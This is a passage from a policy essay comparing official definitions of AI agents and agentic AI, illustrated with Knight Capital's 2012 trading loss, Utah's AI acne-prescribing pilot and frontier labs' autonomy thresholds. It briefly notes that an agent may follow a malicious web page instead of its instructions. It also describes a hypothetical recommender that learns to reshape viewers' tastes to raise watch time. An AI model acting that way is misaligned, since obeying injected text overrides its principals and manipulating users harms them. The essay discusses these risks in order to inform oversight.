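The AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to "AI systems". Article 3(1) defines these as machine-based systems that operate with "varying levels of autonomy" and infer from their input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual surroundings. An explanatory passage excludes software that only follows rules written by people, but includes systems that reason from encoded knowledge. The fixed script for the Lisbon trip would therefore fall outside the Act. Shakey, which planned from a list of logical statements, would probably count as an AI system.

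Some lawmakers doubt that this definition suits agents. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* that one of them, Sergey Lagodinsky, warned that it might not capture agents' autonomous actions. The European Commission takes the opposite view in its online FAQ, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* It acknowledges that "AI agent" has no legal definition and that people use the term for different things, but considers the Act's existing definitions sufficient.

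An agent must therefore follow the same rules as other AI systems, including the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. If it counts as high-risk, further requirements will apply from December 2027 or August 2028. Autonomy matters more directly for the model inside the agent. According to the European Commission, a model's autonomy or tool use can decide whether it is designated as a systemic risk, which gives its developer extra duties.

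The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has a much narrower definition. In its *TechSonar Report 2025-2026* (2025), an AI agent is a single system that uses tools to achieve simple goals, whereas agentic AI co-ordinates several agents to achieve complex ones. The report's example is a medical system in which one agent analyses scans, another retrieves the patient's records, a third suggests diagnoses and a fourth directs the others. The report adds that most practical applications are individual agents under significant human oversight, and so "cannot be considered Agentic AI".

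By this definition, agentic AI had barely begun in 2025, which many people call the year of agents. The EDPS wrote in a November 2025 report that nobody had yet successfully built agentic AI that could manage complex business processes independently. The report's foreword uses the term more loosely, describing agentic AI as systems that achieve goals without constant human intervention, regardless of how many agents they contain.

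In a January 2026 report, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes agentic AI as the result of connecting a large language model, or another foundation model, to tools such as databases, memory and operating systems. A system with only one agent can qualify. The report excludes chatbots that have no external tools, though the ICO had seen companies call them AI agents.

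Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, also includes language models in its definition. Its *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that "uses language models to meet a goal". Darous, writing for the French authority, quotes a broader definition from CIANum, in which an agent is a program that makes decisions or carries out actions using AI models, which need not be language models.

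In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), the US standards institute, NIST, defined an agent system as at least one generative model and software that gives it tools for "discretionary actions". NIST uses "agentic AI" as another name for the same thing. It sought advice only on systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves, so WebGPT, which could only read web pages, would be outside the notice's scope.

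Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, is less strict about which technology counts as agentic AI. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) defines agentic AI systems as ones that use agents to plan over several steps towards specified objectives. The framework focuses on agents built on language models but notes that others follow fixed rules.

| Text | Language model required? | Several agents required? | Minimum level of autonomy? |
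|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, 2024 | No | No | None specified |
| European Commission FAQ | No, but agents typically contain a general-purpose model | No, though some people use "agentic AI" that way | None specified |
| EDPS, November 2025 | Not stated | Yes, for "agentic AI" | None: it may need some user input or run alone |
| ICO, January 2026 | Yes, or another foundation model | No | None specified |
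| AEPD, February 2026 | Yes | No | None: the organisation decides for each use |
| CIANum, quoted by Darous | No, any AI model | No | None: it has a scale of five levels |
| NIST, January 2026 | Yes, or another generative model | No | None: agents may run with little or no oversight |
| IMDA, January 2026 | No, but its advice is about agents that have one | No | None: it describes four degrees of human involvement |

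None of these texts requires a particular level of autonomy, and only the EDPS requires several agents. The texts that require a language or generative model exclude Shakey and Remote Agent, so they can't support a date before the 2020s. But regulators wrote them to describe the products they expected to deal with, not to record the history of such systems. The AEPD itself mentions that digital agents are older than AI.

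Of these documents, only the AI Act is law. The ICO states that its report is not guidance, and NIST was asking questions. A company can't avoid data protection law by showing that its product falls outside one of these descriptions.

### Too broad and too narrow

In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) compared eleven official and private definitions with technical documents from six AI developers. They concluded that the definitions include harmless systems and exclude dangerous ones.

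In their view, definitions are too broad when they depend on words such as "reason" and "decide", which people also apply to software that only produces text. They make a similar complaint about the G7 group of wealthy democracies, whose principles for "advanced AI" concentrate on the most capable models. A huge model that only answers questions can't change anything by itself, while a smaller, older one can do a lot of damage if it runs in a loop and can write to a database.

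Regulators' definitions are too narrow when they require multiple agents, and Osmond and Jego have a strong case against the EDPS on this point. Its definition would exclude a single coding agent that could delete a company's customer records but include the four medical agents in the EDPS's own example, even if they only suggested diagnoses to a doctor.

The criticism is less fair to other regulators. Osmond and Jego finished their article in March 2026 but judged Singapore by a framework from 2020 and NIST by one from 2023. Singapore and NIST had each published a text specifically about agents in January 2026, and both texts cover a single model with tools. NIST's focus on lasting changes to the outside world is close to what Osmond and Jego recommend. They also warn that defining agentic AI as "Level 4 or 5" gives less autonomous agents a safe harbour, but none of the eleven definitions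 they survey sets such a level.

Another of their examples is a company that takes a freely available model, puts it in a loop and connects it to a live database. They argue that the AI Act doesn't make clear who would be liable, because it separates the "provider" who develops a system from the "deployer" who uses it. But a company that builds a system around someone else's model and puts it into service under its own name is a provider under the Act. It may still be hard to work out who caused a particular failure.

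Osmond and Jego want regulators to examine engineering decisions, such as which tools an agent can call and whether it runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its mistakes can't spread. This is good advice, but they go too far in claiming that an agent's standing instructions strictly limit its behaviour. An agent can't use a payment tool it doesn't have, but if it has one and is told not to spend more than 500 euros, it may misread the instruction or follow a malicious web page instead. Assessors should therefore give much more weight to the permissions an agent lacks than to what its prompt forbids.

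### Whether autonomy comes in degrees

In the article, Osmond and Jego argue that "levels of autonomy" are a fallacy. They argue that autonomy appears when developers stop asking a model for a single answer and put it in a loop where it calls tools and reads the results, which they consider a structural change rather than a point on a scale.

Supervision alone doesn't explain the difference between a chatbot and an agent. If a traveller stops reading a chatbot's replies, the chatbot still can't email the hotel. Someone has to add tools and a loop that runs the model repeatedly. An assessor should ask whether a system has them, which is a yes-or-no question.

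The answer doesn't distinguish one agent from another, though. The agent that warned the hotel about the late flight could run with any of these settings:

- It asks its owner before every tool call.
- It searches freely but asks before it sends a message or spends money.
- It asks only before spending more than 100 euros.
- It never asks, and its owner can read a log afterwards.

The loop is the same in all four, but the agent can do progressively more before anyone has a chance to stop it. Osmond and Jego come close to accepting this elsewhere in the article, where they describe autonomy as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's output and the tool call. Developers can require confirmation for some calls and not others, so autonomy in that sense comes in degrees.

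IMDA assesses an agent's "action-space" and its autonomy separately. The action-space is what the agent is permitted to do, such as whether it can only read data or also change it, and whether it can reach systems outside the organisation. Autonomy depends on how detailed the agent's instructions are and how closely people are involved. For human involvement, IMDA uses four degrees adapted from Feng and colleagues' scale, from a human who approves every step to one who only observes. Reducing action-space and autonomy to one score would be a mistake, because an unsupervised agent that can only search a public library catalogue has a lot of autonomy but can do little harm.

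Such a scale ranks arrangements but does not measure the distance between them, so level 4 is not necessarily twice as risky as level 2. It is still useful because the same agent may need different levels of autonomy for different jobs. The AEPD recommends controls that let an organisation adjust autonomy for each use, from independent operation when the risk is low to mandatory human intervention when it is high.

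### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Software with almost no agency can do serious damage. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than 460 million dollars because of a program that only followed rules. The US Securities and Exchange Commission explained the cause in a 2013 order against the firm.

The program received customers' orders and split them into smaller ones, which it sent to stock exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg, but a technician failed to copy the code to one of eight servers. When trading opened, orders carrying that signal reached the eighth server and started Power Peg.

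Power Peg was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the part of the program that counted completed trades, so the function no longer stopped when an order was filled. While handling 212 customer orders, the program made over four million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Staff made matters worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those as well.

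The program had no model of the market, could not change its methods, and did not pursue a profit. It meets almost no recent definition of an agent, and the AI Act would probably exclude it too, because it only carried out rules written by people. It was dangerous because it was allowed to trade very quickly, with nobody approving the orders and no overall limit that would stop it. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error with Power Peg, but nobody acted on them.

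The case doesn't prove that agency is harmless. It shows that a regulator who examines only "agentic" systems will miss some dangerous ones.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

A pilot in Utah shows how autonomy can grow without any change to the software. Since 5 October 2026 the state has allowed an AI system from the company Nolla Health to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review described the arrangement that month in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and doctors' supervision loosens in stages:

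| Patients | What doctors do |
|---|---|
| The first 100 | Approve every prescription before it takes effect |
| Up to the 500th | Review decisions afterwards |
| After the 500th | Check a weekly sample |

In Feng and colleagues' terms, the doctor starts as an approver and becomes an observer, though the system's permissions and range of tasks can stay the same throughout. An assessor who recorded only "AI system that prescribes acne treatments" would miss this change between the fiftieth patient and the five-thousandth.

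The stages make statistical sense. A mistake that affects one patient in a hundred has about a 37% chance of not appearing in the first hundred patients, but less than a 1% chance of not appearing in the first five hundred. By the time doctors move to sampling, they have probably seen any mistake that common, provided they recognise it.

Rarer mistakes become harder to find after that. Suppose the weekly sample covers one prescription in ten, and one prescription in a thousand is wrong. Doctors would find a mistake about once every 10,000 patients, and by then ten people would have received a wrong prescription. This may be acceptable for an acne cream but not for a drug that can stop the heart.

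Osmond and Jego's structural test would not distinguish the three stages, because nobody has added or removed a loop. Using human confirmation as the criterion, as they also suggest, would distinguish the stages before and after patient 100 but not those before and after patient 500, since doctors no longer confirm anything beforehand in either later stage. Only a record of how much people check, and when, would show both changes.

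### Does agency bring its own dangers?

Chan and colleagues expect increasingly agentic systems to cause more harms that are systemic, affecting whole groups or institutions, and delayed, so people may not notice them for a long time.

Suppose a video service trains a system to maximise the hours people watch over the next year. The designers specify the goal but leave the means open. The system could recommend videos that each viewer already likes, but it might also learn to recommend videos that gradually change people's tastes so that they watch more. Employees don't approve individual recommendations, and each one looks harmless by itself. By the time researchers notice that millions of viewers' interests have changed, the change may be very hard to reverse.

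Agency isn't necessary for delayed harm, but it makes such harm harder to predict. A bank that uses a fixed formula to refuse loans in certain neighbourhoods can make them poorer for decades, and the formula has no agency. But an auditor can read the formula and see the problem before anyone applies for a loan. An auditor couldn't check the video system this way, because nobody wrote down its strategy. The harms that Chan and colleagues described in 2023 were largely ones they expected rather than ones they had observed.

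In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue that the risks to safety, privacy and security grow as people hand over more control. Their scale of autonomy runs from a model that has no influence on what a program does next to one that can write and run new code. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People caught the error by comparing the warning with other systems, but a fully autonomous system might have responded before anyone checked.

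This is a strong argument for keeping people in charge of decisions that could start a war, but it is less convincing as a general rule because human checks can become a formality. IMDA says that continuous oversight of every agent becomes impractical at scale, and warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. The AEPD lists what a human supervisor needs to be effective, including the authority to change the result, enough information and enough time for each decision, but an employee who approves 2,000 actions a day does not have that time.

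Mitchell and colleagues' scale also mixes agency with autonomy. A coding agent that writes and runs its own programs ranks near the top even if a developer approves every command. Utah's prescribing system, which picks from a short list, would rank much lower, even when doctors review only a sample of its decisions.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a different solution in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They want researchers to build a "Scientist AI" that is highly capable but has no goals of its own and little ability to act. It would develop theories to explain data and answer questions with probabilities. It could also supervise agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm, and the surrounding software would block the action if that chance was too high.

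As in the older argument about tools and agents, somebody could put the Scientist AI itself in a loop and give it tools, and would have commercial reasons to do so. Its effectiveness as a guard also depends on where the limit on risk is set. If an agent took 1,000 independent actions, each with a one in 1,000 chance of serious harm, the chance of serious harm occurring at least once would be about 63%, so the guard would have to consider the agent's actions together as well as one by one. Even so, a capable adviser that cannot act has fewer ways to cause harm than an agent with the same knowledge, and the proposal gives developers a reason to ask whether a job needs an agent.

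### Who gets the blame

Some critics object to the word "agentic" because it lets companies shift the blame. A company that says "our agent deleted your records" sounds as if it is apologizing for a disobedient employee. This obscures the company's own part in giving a program permission to delete the records and not checking what it was doing.

Osmond and Jego find such language in official documents too. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warns that agentic AI might autonomously determine new uses for personal data. Osmond and Jego object that this treats the software like an employee reconsidering its job, when the actual cause of any new use would be a developer's failure to restrict the software's access.

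Chan and colleagues hold that recognising agency in a system doesn't reduce human responsibility. They use the word to emphasise that developers don't fully control what such systems do. A company that knows this has more reason to take precautions, just as a dog's owner can't excuse a bite by saying that the dog acted on its own.

Data protection authorities also say that organisations remain responsible for the AI agents they use. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) quotes the British regulator's view that AI agency "does not mean the removal of human, and therefore organisational, responsibility". *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance*, on the legal blog Inside Privacy, reports a similar position in Spain, where an agent may process personal data but the organisation that deploys it remains legally responsible. American regulators took the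 same approach to Knight Capital's much simpler software and fined the firm 12 million dollars.

Deciding who is responsible is more difficult. If an agent sends a patient's file to the wrong clinic, the fault may lie with the model's developer, the hospital that connected it to the files, or the employee who gave it a careless instruction. IMDA advises organisations to agree on these responsibilities with their suppliers and staff in advance.

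### How laboratories set their thresholds

The leading AI laboratories have safety frameworks that require stronger precautions when a model reaches certain thresholds. The autonomy thresholds depend on what a model can do, not on whether anyone calls it agentic, and they mostly concern AI research. The laboratories worry that a model able to do this research by itself could speed up AI progress so much that people could not control it.

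| Framework | What reaches a threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | A model as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer; at a higher threshold, fully automated AI research |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | A model that could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |
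| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 | Models that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one |

Not all of these abilities are easy to measure. A long time horizon can't show by itself whether a model could replace a research team. Anthropic has therefore also asked its own researchers whether a model could do a junior colleague's job. Their answers are informed judgements, but the researchers have an interest in the result.

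Assessing only a model's abilities also leaves out what it has permission to do. Anthropic partly addresses this by separately considering models that its staff rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive systems. Such a model might do serious damage even if it is only moderately good at working alone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) adds checks based on where a model will run, requiring one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

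The thresholds are meant for catastrophic risks, so they are little help in assessing ordinary uses. The model behind a prescribing service could fall far below all of them and still harm patients.

### What an assessor should record

One of the AEPD's examples is an agent that notices a business trip in an employee's calendar and books the travel. The AEPD recommends first working out what rules would apply if an office assistant or an outside travel agency did the same job with the same information. The assessor can then consider what changes because software is doing it. This approach works whatever the seller calls the product.

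The assessor should start with the agent's permissions, because they limit the damage it can do. The assessor should list every system the agent can read or change, and any limits on its spending or speed. This list is difficult to make for an agent that operates a computer through its screen, because, as IMDA points out, such an agent can do anything a person could do with the same computer and browser.

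**Reversibility** is separate from permission, because two actions that need the same permission can differ in how easy they are to undo. An email is easy to discard as a draft but not once it has reached a customer's inbox. The AEPD gives permanent deletion, sending messages and making payments as examples of irreversible actions that should require human approval.

The assessor should record who checks what at each **approval point**, whether they check before or after the agent acts, and whether they have the time and authority to refuse. The assessor should also date the entry, because supervision may loosen as people come to trust the agent.

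An assessment of task length should cover both how long a job the agent attempts and how long it can run before someone checks on it. It should also include evidence from tests, at a success rate that suits the job.

The **range of goals** determines how well earlier tests predict a system's later performance. Results from five hundred acne patients are good evidence about the next acne patient, and much stronger evidence than five hundred successful errands of different kinds provide about an errand that nobody has tried.

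| | Knight Capital's program, 2012 | Utah's prescribing system after patient 500 | An agent that books weekend trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Sending orders to stock exchanges, with no effective overall limit | Prescribing from a short list of topical treatments | Reading a calendar and paying for travel within a budget |
| Reversibility | Very little, since most of the trades stood | A patient can stop the treatment, but may already have had side effects | Depends on each airline's and hotel's refund rules |
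| Approval points | None for individual orders | None beforehand; doctors check a weekly sample | The owner confirms payments, unless the setting is off |
| Task length | A fraction of a second per order, but 45 minutes before staff stopped it | One prescription at a time | Minutes, or days if it waits for prices to fall |
| Range of goals | Filling share orders | Treating acne | Almost any trip |

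Existing security practice covers part of this. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found wide agreement among those who answered NIST's questions that basic cybersecurity principles still apply to agents but need adapting. One such principle is least privilege, giving a program only the access its job requires. If an agent's job changes with every request, so does the access it needs, and an assessor may have to update the permissions row as often as the approval row.
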